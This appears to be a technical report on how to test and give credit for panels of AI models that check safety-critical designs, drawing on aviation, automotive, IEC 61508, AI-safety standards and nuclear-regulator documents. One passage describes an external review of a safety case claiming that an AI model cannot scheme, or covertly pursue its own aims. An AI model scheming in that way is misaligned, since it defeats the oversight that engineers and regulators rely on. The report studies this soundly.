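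Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. Someone with no prior belief about a system can expect only an even chance that a failure-free period will be followed by another of the same length. By the same reasoning, a panel that has handled 3,000 demands without a joint failure has about a 50% chance of one in the next 3,000. A stronger conclusion needs other evidence, but they found that a good development record or a diverse design adds only modestly to what testing can show.

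According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

AI assessors have one advantage over flight software in testing, because a team can run thousands of hazard analyses through a model much faster than a plant would produce them. Establishing the right answers is the slow part. If an expert needs two hours per analysis, 3,000 analyses take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work.

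### Repeated runs on one item

A team might try to reach 3,000 by running 300 items ten times each. If the panel always fails on certain items and never on others, the ten runs of an item carry no more information than one. The Kish formula for correlated votes also applies to correlated test results:

effective demands = n / [1 + (m − 1)r],

where n is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per item and r the correlation between runs of the same item. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545 independent demands, and the limit after a clean result is 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary.

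Slight variations on one item can be almost as repetitive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many questions from templates by changing names, quantities and other details. Some models never failed on certain templates, which put their failure rate below about 5 in a million, but that bound applies only to questions from those templates. When models did fail, the failures often clustered at a few values of one number, while changing a person's name made little difference. A test set with thousands of names but only a few numbers could miss nearly all of these failures.

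### Three models and nine chemicals

The Hull study shows how small a sample can be once repeat readings of the same page are discounted. Tunctürk and colleagues, at the University of Hull and two other universities, saved the European Chemicals Agency's pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Three models read each page ten times and returned the codes for the substance's official hazard statements. An answer was correct only if its codes matched the agency's record exactly. The vote combined the models' answers by keeping each code that a majority of them reported.

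| Assessor | Failed runs | Substances with a failure, of 9 | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, predicted | | | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The predicted range combines the three models' separate results on the assumption that they fail independently, and the measured range comes from the votes themselves. Voting was much safer than relying on Gemini or Qwen alone, but there is no sign that it was safer than relying on GPT-5-mini, which never failed. The researchers recommend comparing a panel with its best member rather than its average one, because a designer who turns down the panel still has to choose a single model.

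The ranges understate the uncertainty because they show only how far the estimate moves under different prior assumptions and leave out sampling uncertainty. The calculation also treated all 267 valid runs as independent, although Qwen failed on every run of three substances and on no run of the other six. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. If the nine substances had been a random sample, which they were not, GPT-5-mini's record of no failures would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 28%.

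The researchers repeated the analysis with each substance counted once. GPT-5-mini's range widened to 0.004–0.335, and the predicted range for the vote widened to 0.048–0.407. These ranges overlap so much that the data cannot show whether the panel or its best member is more reliable.

They are even weaker evidence about joint failure. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, whereas about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This does little to show that the two models have different weaknesses, because all their failures were on the seven substances with several hazard statements. Gemini failed on one of these substances and Qwen on three. If the substances each model failed on had been picked at random from the seven, the two models would have had none in common four times out of seven.

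### When the vote itself fails

The program that combines the answers can fail too. If it does so with probability v, and the models defeat the vote with probability J, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)J.

Adding models can reduce J but not v. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a v of 0.001 for the predicted range above. Increasing v to 0.05 raised the range to 0.083–0.108, which removed most of the advantage over Gemini alone. At a v of 0.10, the range was 0.131–0.155, which is worse than Gemini alone.

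The study's only wrong vote came from the combining rule. A server error had lost Gemini's answer on one acetone run, so the vote kept a code only if both remaining models reported it. One model omitted a correct code, and the vote dropped it. A rule that kept every code reported by any model would have retained it. The reliability calculation did not include this two-model fallback, so a team should test what its panel does when an assessor fails to answer.

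The researchers also varied the share of failures with a common cause, and the result hardly changed. This offers limited reassurance, because they used a beta factor, which leaves out weaknesses that only Gemini and Qwen share, and they capped common-cause failures at the best model's own failure rate, which was very low.

### The worst case that fits the data

Sometimes a team has results for single assessors and for pairs, but not for the whole panel. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate for this situation, a guaranteed limit that does not depend on how the failures are related. It takes four steps:

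1. List every possible pattern of success and failure. Three assessors have eight patterns, and four have sixteen.
2. From the test results, calculate how often each assessor succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and so on for any larger groups tested.
3. Put confidence limits around each of these rates, wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence.
4. Search all the ways of assigning probabilities to the patterns that respect these limits, and report the one with the worst reliability.

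The last step uses linear programming, a standard method of searching for the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. The earlier limits for three assessors, based on their individual and pairwise miss rates, are a small example. The guarantee holds because the search includes the true probabilities whenever the confidence limits are right.

If the whole panel has judged the same items, counting joint outcomes directly is better than using the certificate. The certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 41.2% for the four-stage chain. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of 717 missions, which gives an ordinary lower confidence limit of about 50%. For most safety panels, running every assessor on every item costs little compared with labelling the items, so the certificate is mainly useful for older data or for systems too costly to run as a whole.

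### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

A Gaussian copula fitted to data on pairs gives a more precise answer than the worst case, but the answer can be wrong, as in the earlier example where it gives 39.2% instead of the true 33.0%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that example with samples of different sizes and checked how often the copula's 95% lower limit was in fact below the true rate:

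| Missions in each simulated study | Studies with a valid copula limit | Studies with a valid worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 100% |
| 500 | 7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 100% |

More data only narrowed the interval around the wrong figure. When the simulated data followed a Gaussian copula, the limits were valid 94% to 96% of the time. Data on single assessors and pairs look identical in the two cases, so the team could not have detected the problem by checking them. Chen's results with 67 real models show that the danger extends beyond simulations.

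### Stopping when the numbers look good

The sample sizes in the first table assume that the team fixes the number of demands in advance. A team that adds items after each failure until the limit looks acceptable will make false claims more than 5% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that allows stopping at any moment. It works like a bet against the hypothesis that the panel is not good enough. To claim a joint failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the team starts with a stake of 1 and after each demand multiplies it by

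1 + λ(y − 0.999),

where y is 1 if the panel succeeds and 0 if it fails jointly, and λ is the size of the bet. The team may make the claim once the stake reaches 20. If the true success rate is 99.9% or lower, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

With the largest allowed λ, just over 1, the stake reaches 20 after about 3,000 clean demands, as in the rule of three, but one joint failure reduces it to zero. With λ at 0.5, the team needs about 6,000 clean demands, and each joint failure adds only about 1,400 more. Repeating items would break the guarantee, because a panel that has just passed an item will probably pass it again.

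### The operating mix and its rare cases

All these limits apply only to the mix of cases in the test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates tests meant to find faults, which favour difficult cases, from tests meant to show how often a system fails in use. A difficult test set can expose a panel's shared weaknesses, but the panel's failure rate on that set is not its failure rate in use. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), on turning written requirements into engineering models, reports no failures in 604 cases but limits the resulting claim, a failure rate below about 0.5%, to the mixture of four AI back ends that it tested.

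A team can test difficult cases more often than they occur in operation, then correct for this by weighting the miss rate for each class of case by that class's share in operation. If the panel misses 3 of 300 simple hazards and 60 of 300 complex ones, its raw miss rate is 10.5%. The weighted rate is 1.95% if complex hazards make up 5% of those in service, and 4.8% if they make up 20%.

The correct weights are often uncertain, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes the method behind the Hull study, uses ranges for them. The Hull researchers had no usage records and assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with one hazard statement. Letting this share vary from 5% to 35% widened the vote's predicted range by nearly half.

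A panel can have an acceptable average miss rate and still miss too many hazards of one kind. If that kind makes up 1% of cases, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If there are no joint failures among those 30, the panel could still miss 9.5% of hazards of that kind. If such hazards could kill people, the team should set a separate limit for them. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 such cases with no joint failures, and a random sample would need about 30,000 items to include that many.

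The format of the test items also matters. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt altered an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A panel that will read scanned forms in use should therefore be tested on scanned forms.

### Wrong labels and familiar items

Experts can overlook the same hazards as the models. If a panel catches all 3,000 hazards that the experts identified, but the experts and every model missed ten others, the panel's real miss rate is 0.33%, more than three times the limit that the team would claim. Those ten are among the designs that everyone called safe. If there are 27,000 such designs, rechecking 1,000 of them would probably find none of the ten.

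Zhao recommends estimating labelling errors from a sample of carefully audited cases. A team can also plant known faults in sound designs so that it knows the right answer for certain, but planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

The test items may also have been in the models' training data. The chemical classifications in the Hull study are public, so part of the test may have measured memory. The researchers could tell the models to rely on the page but could not enforce it. If the models had memorized the answers to 1,000 of 3,000 items, only the other 2,000 would measure performance on new cases, and the limit after a clean result would rise from 0.10% to 0.15%. Unpublished items from the team's own work avoid most of this problem, as long as the team has not used them to improve its prompts.

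### After a model update

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested, so a model upgrade voids it. Zhao adds that changes to system prompts, document retrieval, filters and request routing can also invalidate earlier evidence. Some of these changes happen without the user's knowledge. The Hull researchers used GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash under their general names, without specifying dated versions, so those names could later refer to different models.

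Improving one assessor can make a panel worse. Suppose two assessors each miss 30 of 1,000 hazards, with 5 hazards missed by both. After an update, the first misses only 20, but the second also misses 15 of those, so the pair misses three times as many hazards as before.

Some test evidence may still count after an update. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic result from all the prior beliefs compatible with what an engineer can justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how this method can carry evidence over to a new version if there is reason to think the new version is "no worse" than the old one. A related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), drops the assumption that test results are independent. For a panel, "no worse" has to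 refer to joint failures, and a better score for one member does not establish that the panel fails jointly no more often than before.

Testing again is usually simpler. The labels are the expensive part and remain valid, so running a new model on 3,000 existing items costs little more than the model calls. The items gradually become less useful if the team keeps choosing models and prompts that do well on them, so the team should add new items regularly.

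### A measurement procedure

1. Write down the claim before testing. For example: "For pressure systems at this site, this panel, with these model versions and prompts and the any-flag rule, misses fewer than 1 in 100 hazards, with 95% confidence."
2. Divide the cases into classes, estimate each class's share from records of real use, and set separate limits for rare classes with severe consequences.
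3. Fix the number of dangerous items. For a limit of 1 in 100, 299 items allow no joint failures, 473 allow one and 628 allow two. Add sound items to measure false alarms.
4. Collect unpublished items from separate cases, and have experts label them before they see any AI verdict.
5. Run the whole system as it will operate, including document conversion, the combining rule and the response to a lost answer. Record every assessor's first verdict.
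6. Count each item once. Calculate the upper limit on joint failures for each class, weight the classes by their share in use, and compare the panel with its best member on the same items.
7. Audit a random sample of the items that the experts and the whole panel called safe.
8. Store the exact configuration with the results, and repeat the test when a model, prompt, tool or the mix of cases changes.

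## How do standards treat an AI that checks safety work?

A team that has tested its panel this way knows, at a stated confidence, how often the panel misses a hazard. But safety standards treat a program that helps engineers build or check a system as a tool, so a panel that reviews designs in advance falls under the rules for tools, not the rules for redundant channels. The rules for tools depend on what an error in the tool could do and whether a later step would catch it, not on a measured failure rate.

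An error in flight software can contribute directly to an accident, but an error in a tool used to develop that software affects safety only if it makes the software behave wrongly and every later check misses it. Pothon, an aviation software consultant, illustrates this with a tool that generates source code. If the tool crashes, it produces no software to fly. If it writes code with a syntax error, the compiler rejects the code. If it mislabels a comment or creates data that nothing uses, the aircraft still behaves correctly.

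### Aviation's three criteria

The rules are in DO-178C and its companion for tools, DO-330. A developer must qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it does a specified job correctly, if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5. It depends on the development level of the software, A to D, and on three criteria:

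| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put a fault into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss a fault, when the result also justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss a fault, with no other work cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI model that writes flight code would fall under criterion 1. If the model instead replaces a human code review, criterion 3 applies. If the team also drops some tests because the model found nothing wrong, criterion 2 applies. The same model, with the same error rate, can therefore need very different amounts of evidence.

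The step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 matters most to anyone who buys a model. At TQL-5, the user must define what the tool has to do and show that it does this in the user's own setting. TQL-4 also requires records from the tool's development, which Pothon says may be difficult to obtain for a commercial tool. An AI company would have to let the aircraft developer or the certification authority examine its training process.

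TQL-5 would still be hard for a language model to reach. Pothon's template for a checking tool's requirement says that the tool shall detect a named error if the code for a given design element differs from a given sequence. A model that catches this error on 97 runs out of 100 does not meet the requirement. The team could propose a requirement that allows a small miss rate, but would have to persuade the authority to accept it.

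### If someone verifies the output

A tool needs no qualification if people or other tools fully verify what it produces, because they would catch its errors. Developers often use an unqualified code generator on this basis, but they must then do all the testing of the finished software. Qualifying the generator may earn them credit to reduce some of that testing.

This exemption is of limited use for an AI reviewer. An engineer can check a reported fault by looking at the line of code, but can verify a report of no faults only by reviewing the code again. A team can therefore use an unqualified model as an extra reviewer, but it must keep the full human review. In the terms used earlier, the model then gives advice and earns no safety credit.

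### Two dissimilar tools instead of one

The closest precedent for a panel of AI checkers is a proposal to replace one qualified tool with two different ones. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method for qualification, but does not define how much they change the qualification requirements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of industry specialists, discussed this but could not agree. It decided the matter was outside its scope, and the proposed joint paper went no further. Pothon then published his own analysis in 2015, which is one specialist's opinion and not a rule.

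He rejects the obvious shortcut. Aircraft designers may sometimes develop two independent items at level B instead of one at level A, and a team might hope to qualify two tools at TQL-2 instead of one at TQL-1. But two items on an aircraft change its architecture, since one can still work when the other fails. Two tools only change how engineers produce a single piece of software. He therefore works out what each tool could do wrong, case by case:

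| Use of the tool, for level A software | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Generates code | TQL-1 | First generator unqualified; second generator and a comparison program qualified together at TQL-5 |
| Checks, and justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | Both at TQL-5 |
| Checks only | TQL-5 | One at TQL-5, the other unqualified |

The saving for code generators is smaller than it looks because the comparison program must do much more than compare outputs. Two identical outputs can both fail to meet the requirements, so the program must also detect missing functions, undocumented functions and breaches of the coding standard. Some properties, such as the code's longest possible running time, need separate tests. The approach has worked for configuration files and databases, whose correct content is easy to define in advance. Code that implements a complex design generally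 still needs manual review.

In the experiment with coding agents, 18 of the 48 programs contained the same mistake about circles. Two programs picked at random would both contain it about 14% of the time, and comparing them would then show agreement on the wrong answer.

Pothon finds no benefit from redundancy for tools that only check. An unqualified tool earns no credit, so any number of them earn none, which he writes as "n x 0 = 0". He notes that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified programs for a simple job such as comparing two files, where qualification would add little confidence because the programs are already so widely used. Two unqualified checkers may also find more errors than one, but the developer can't use the second to justify skipping a required activity.

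The most useful case is a checker whose results justify cutting other work on level A or B software. Two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 could replace one at TQL-4, so the user would no longer need the vendor's development records. The need for those records is the obstacle to using commercial AI models. Even here, Pothon expects little benefit overall, because few commercial tools are of this kind and the developer would have to agree the reduction with the certification authority.

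### Do two language models count as dissimilar?

Before any reduction, the developer must show that the tools are unlikely to make the same error on the same input. The tools must also be unable to alter each other's output. DO-330 lists ways to avoid common errors, including developing the tools separately, with different staff and processes, and using different technical approaches. The tools can come from the same organisation. Pothon adds that they cannot share code components such as libraries, and that tools written in the same language might not qualify because they rely on the same compiler or interpreter.

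Here is how two possible pairs compare:

| Condition | Two language models from different companies | A language model and a rule-based code analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can alter the other's output | Met if they run separately | Met if they run separately |
| Separate development | Different staff, but one model may have learned from the other's outputs | Usually easy to show |
| No shared components | Hard to show | Easier to show, apart from shared input files |
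| Different technical approach | Not met | Met |

Two language models fail most clearly on technical approach, because both learned to predict text from very large text collections and both read the code in much the same way. Shared components are also a problem, even if the models have no library in common. Pothon was writing about code, but training data plays a similar role in a language model. It determines behaviour that the developers did not write, and an error in it can reappear in every model trained on it. A buyer cannot rule out such a shared error without inspecting the data.

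The Google and Writer models made nearly identical errors, so different company names are weak evidence of separate development. A developer could instead offer a measured joint failure rate, which for AI models would be better evidence than an account of who built them. But neither document sets a maximum acceptable rate.

A second tool can also help to qualify the first by checking its test results, so that the team needs only one tool in daily work. This is risky with two language models because, as Kim and colleagues found, a grader marks mistakes as correct when it shares them.

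### Cars: how likely is someone to notice?

Part 8 of ISO 26262 also covers software tools. Engineers first ask whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, they rate how likely they are to prevent or detect the malfunction. A high rating gives tool confidence level 1, a medium rating gives level 2, and a low rating gives level 3. Only tools at levels 2 and 3 need qualification.

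This rule can give a second checker more credit than aviation's does, because redundant tools can count towards detection. An AI checker can miss errors, so its rating depends on the steps that follow it. If thorough tests would expose nearly everything it missed, it may need no qualification, but most of the assurance then comes from the tests. If the only later step is another AI model, the rating depends on the errors that both models miss. In the earlier worked example, the second assessor caught only 32% of the defects that the first had missed, which would make a high rating difficult to defend.

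The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how its developers built it, validation of the tool itself, and development to a safety standard. Earlier use is weak evidence if the vendor has since changed the model. Evaluating the development process, or showing that it followed a safety standard, takes the vendor's cooperation. That leaves validation, which a user can do without the vendor, using a set of labelled cases. For tools at confidence level 3 used on the most demanding vehicle functions, validation is also one of the two methods the standard recommends most strongly. An AI checker could plausibly qualify this way for a narrow, well-defined task, but reviewing a whole hazard analysis is neither narrow nor well defined.

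### Could an AI be the independent assessor?

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which people who did not do the work judge whether the system is safe enough. The required distance grows with the safety integrity level (SIL):

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or department |
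| SIL 3 | An independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

Where there is a choice, new technology, greater complexity or a lack of experience with similar designs favours the more independent option.

An AI model cannot fill this role under the current standard, which requires the project to appoint one or more persons to carry out the assessment. Independence is also a problem. The rule protects the assessor from deadlines, managers and attachment to the design, and the people who run a model can still be under these pressures even though the model has no career to protect. If the project team chooses the model, writes the prompt and selects the documents, the model's verdict is not independent of the team. The team could also rerun the model until it gives the answer they want. If a model wrongly passes a certain design on 10% of its runs, and the runs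 are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing that design at least once in five runs.

An assessor who uses an AI model as an aid can meet the independence requirement of IEC 61508 even if the project used the same model. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers draft a hazard analysis with a model, and an assessor from another company reviews it with the same one. The assessor counts as independent because the two companies have separate managers and staff, but the model may overlook the same hazard both times. An assessor who relies on AI should find out which models the project used, and judge the evidence before reading any AI verdict.

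### The international report on AI and functional safety

The standards above predate AI models that can review a design. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, discusses how the older safety rules can apply to AI. The certification company Nemko describes this technical report as informative guidance rather than mandatory requirements. According to the report, mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

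TR 5469 sorts AI by usage level and by class, which reflects how well engineers can assure the technology. An AI reviewer belongs to usage level B, which covers AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system. Level B1 applies if the finished function can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot. Class I technology can satisfy existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III. A large language model that somebody else trained on undisclosed data is a strong candidate for Class III, and the report offers no recognised way to assure Class III technology, even at level B.

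The report's view of redundancy is more optimistic than the experiments justify. It describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. It then recommends varying the teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and types of AI. A company that trains its own networks can arrange most of this, but one that rents two language models controls little beyond how it poses the problem and whether one assessor uses a different type of AI.

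The ISO/IEC report also says that a safety argument can use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulation can't show this, because a common cause may exist but be too rare to appear in the simulated cases. Elsewhere, the report is more realistic and accepts that testing can provide only a statistical confidence limit on the error rate, not a hard upper bound. That limit applies to a given mix of inputs, and only if the test data resemble the data in use.

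A successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, is in preparation, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 covers AI that engineers use to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The scope of TR 5469 mentions only design and development, so adding "verify" explicitly brings AI checkers within the rules. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to BSI, the British standards body. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and nobody can claim conformity with the series' requirements while they are still in draft.

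### The car industry's AI specification

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the vehicle safety standards to AI. Its introduction describes it as guidance. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism, which corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C in TR 5469. That list omits level B, so an AI that only reviews a car's design falls outside the document's main purpose, although one clause deals with confidence in the tools developers use to build AI models.

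ISO considers AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Its specification instead helps manufacturers build a separate safety argument for each project. A manufacturer could use a measured joint failure rate as evidence in that argument, but the specification doesn't set a standard amount of credit for a second AI.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, worked through an example in which an AI estimates the charge left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They paired the AI with a simple conventional monitor rather than a second AI. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the AI's output before the battery overheats. Engineers can then put the strictest safety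 requirements on the monitor, which they know how to verify.

This works fully only if the monitor can step in for every way the AI might fail. Otherwise some of the safety requirements still apply to the AI, as they did for several faults in the battery example. A design review has no quantity like battery temperature for a monitor to measure. The best substitute is a conventional check of one specific property, such as whether a relief valve opens below the vessel's rated pressure. People or the AI must still do the rest of the review.

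### What the nuclear regulators have published

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). Its disclaimer says that the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance, and that if one regulator accepts an AI system, the other two are not committed to accepting it.

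The paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have. AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems has little autonomy, but its failure could be serious. People have time to verify its output before acting on it, and the regulators say this verification needs a robust process because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. They also warn that using the same AI system at several reactor sites could cause a common failure at all of them. A shared AI reviewer would create that risk across a fleet of plants.

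The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest classifying a tool by considering whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. These are nearly the same questions used in aviation. The regulators' only statement on redundancy is that diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation are likely to remain applicable to AI, and they give no figure for what a second model is worth. Their clearest advice is to use the simplest possible technology alongside the AI.

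The paper also shows how an AI with no safety role can add risk. An AI might study a turbine's maintenance records and recommend less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts more demands on its protection system. A second AI that judged only whether the plan was good for the turbine would miss the problem too.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026) is the most detailed and most sceptical of these documents. It is a consultancy's advice to the regulator, ONR, and does not bind operators. ONR expects two kinds of evidence for a computer-based system, good development and independent examination. Adelard sees problems with both for AI, because developers have little settled good practice to follow and independent examiners can often only test the trained model from outside.

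Adelard does not expect conventional redundancy to be available in most cases, because engineers would use an ordinary program instead of the AI if one could do the job. The backup will therefore usually be a person. Adelard accepts that some AI may be so complex that only another AI can monitor it, and suggests that the monitor could be simpler or easier to explain. It does not say how much credit such a monitor should earn.

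Adelard's one firm recommendation on numbers is that nobody should treat a model's reported confidence in an answer as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation. Three models that each report 99% confidence in a "safe" verdict therefore do not give a one-in-a-million chance of error, and each 99% figure may itself be wrong.

Adelard also doubts that testing alone can provide the necessary confidence in an AI component. It argues that small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, so correct answers on two cases are weak evidence about a case between them. This is a strong objection to any claim that a model is right on every input. It is a weaker objection to the statistical tests described earlier, which estimate a failure rate from random cases and do not assume that similar cases give similar answers. Those tests do depend on the mix of cases staying the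 same, and Adelard notes that AI performance is sensitive to changes in that mix.

Adelard would have operators justify the whole system around the AI, because the AI itself is so hard to justify. They can show that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that something else prevents those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. An AI that proposes designs can fail 99 times in 100 and still be worth using if a reliable conventional method then picks out the good design. But if the AI is the last check before construction, no later step can catch what it misses.

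### Which documents bind anyone?

| Document | Status | Treatment of a second AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | An accepted way to show compliance; a developer who uses it must meet its objectives | No defined credit; any reduction needs the authority's agreement |
| ISO 26262, Part 8 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | May count as a way to detect the first tool's errors |
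| IEC 61508 | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | Cannot replace the independent human assessor |
| TR 5469 | Informative report | Recommends diversity, with no amount of credit |
| TS 22440 | In preparation | Scope includes AI used for verification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance for AI in vehicles | Left to each project's safety argument |
| Three-regulator paper | Neither requirements nor guidance | Diversity and redundancy likely to remain applicable |
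| Adelard's report | Advice to ONR | Possible as a monitor, with no amount of credit |

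## How can a panel of AI assessors enter a safety case?

No standard or regulator sets an amount of credit for a second AI checker, so a team that wants credit has to argue for it in its own safety case. In an invented example, engineers at a chemical plant have updated its hazard analysis. Three AI models from different companies each read the analysis and the plant's drawings, looking for serious hazards that the engineers left out. All three report that nothing is missing.

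### Writing a claim that others can attack

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a method for safety cases, separates what somebody measured from what the measurement means. In the example, the measured claim is that three named model versions, given certain documents and prompts, reported no missing hazard. Anyone can confirm that from the logs. The useful claim is that the analysis lists every serious hazard at the plant. This follows from the measured claim only if the documents were complete, the models can recognise hazards of this kind, and they would not all overlook the same hazard. Assurance 2.0 puts such conditions in a side-claim, which needs its own evidence.

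Reviewers attack the case with defeaters, which are written doubts about a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. In a finished case, the team has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. These are the strongest ones in the example:

| Doubt | Possible answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The drawings omit a pipe or valve | An engineer compares them with the plant | Later changes to the plant |
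| All three models overlook the same hazard | A test that counts joint misses | Kinds of hazard that were not in the test |
| The test hazards were easier than real omissions | Test on omissions from real projects | Omissions that nobody has found yet |
| An engineer dismissed a correct alarm | A second engineer reviews each dismissal | Mistakes that both engineers make |
| A supplier changed a model after the test | Fix the version and repeat the test | Changes that the supplier does not announce |

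*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason whenever somebody dismisses a doubt. A later reviewer can then see whether "the models would have noticed" was the only reason.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a critical review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that an AI model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and then criticised the other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing side-conditions and unresolved doubts.

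AI models can generate doubts about a safety case, known as defeaters, as well as verdicts on it. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) works with 171 AI-generated defeaters that people had reviewed by hand. They cover two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Using AI to generate doubts needs no argument about independence, because an engineer can judge each doubt on its merits.

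### When a second line of evidence helps

Safety cases sometimes support one claim with two lines of evidence, such as a mathematical proof and a long test. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several forms of this. In one, separate teams of analysts study the same evidence without communicating, which is close to what three models do when they read the same file.

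Each line rests on assumptions. Let p be the chance that one line's assumptions are false, and α the doubt about the claim that remains even if they are true. If the claim is treated as false whenever the assumptions fail, the total doubt is at most

α(1 − p) + p.

For two similar lines, the doubt is at most

α(1 − r) + r,

where r is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. With α and p at 10%, one line gives 81% confidence. Two lines give 89.1% if r is 1% and 85.5% if r is 5%. If r is 10%, the assumptions always fail together and confidence stays at 81%. (The formula is cautious, since it gives no extra credit when both lines are sound.) Three models that read the same incomplete drawing are in this last position, and the extra verdicts do nothing to answer the doubt about the drawing.

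A second line of evidence can add less confidence than expected, or even lower it. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a program that had passed both thousands of tests and a formal check against its specification. With one set of starting beliefs, each line alone left about 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%, more than the 1.4% predicted by multiplying the doubts. With another set, the tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding the successful formal check reduced it to 96.7%.

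The reason is that a pass can be evidence of a wrong specification. In that second example, the program had less than a 1% chance of passing the check against a correct specification, but was certain to pass against a wrong one. The pass therefore raised the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification made it more likely both that the program was unreliable and that the testers had failed to recognise errors.

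Littlewood and Wright found this case by searching for extreme beliefs, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. But something similar could easily happen with AI reviewers. A model that cannot understand a drawing may report no hazards, so a clean report on a very complicated plant could mean that the model understood little of it.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses simpler arithmetic. If one line of argument gives 95% confidence and an independent one gives 90%, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. If the team is only 90% sure that the two lines are independent, it multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gets 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the better line alone.

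That is harsh, because it treats the whole argument as worthless if independence fails, even though the better line would still hold. Including that line's 95% gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. But a team could hardly defend 90% confidence that AI models fail independently, since researchers have often found their errors correlated. As that confidence approaches zero, the result approaches 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the better line's figure as a conservative bound when nobody can justify independence.

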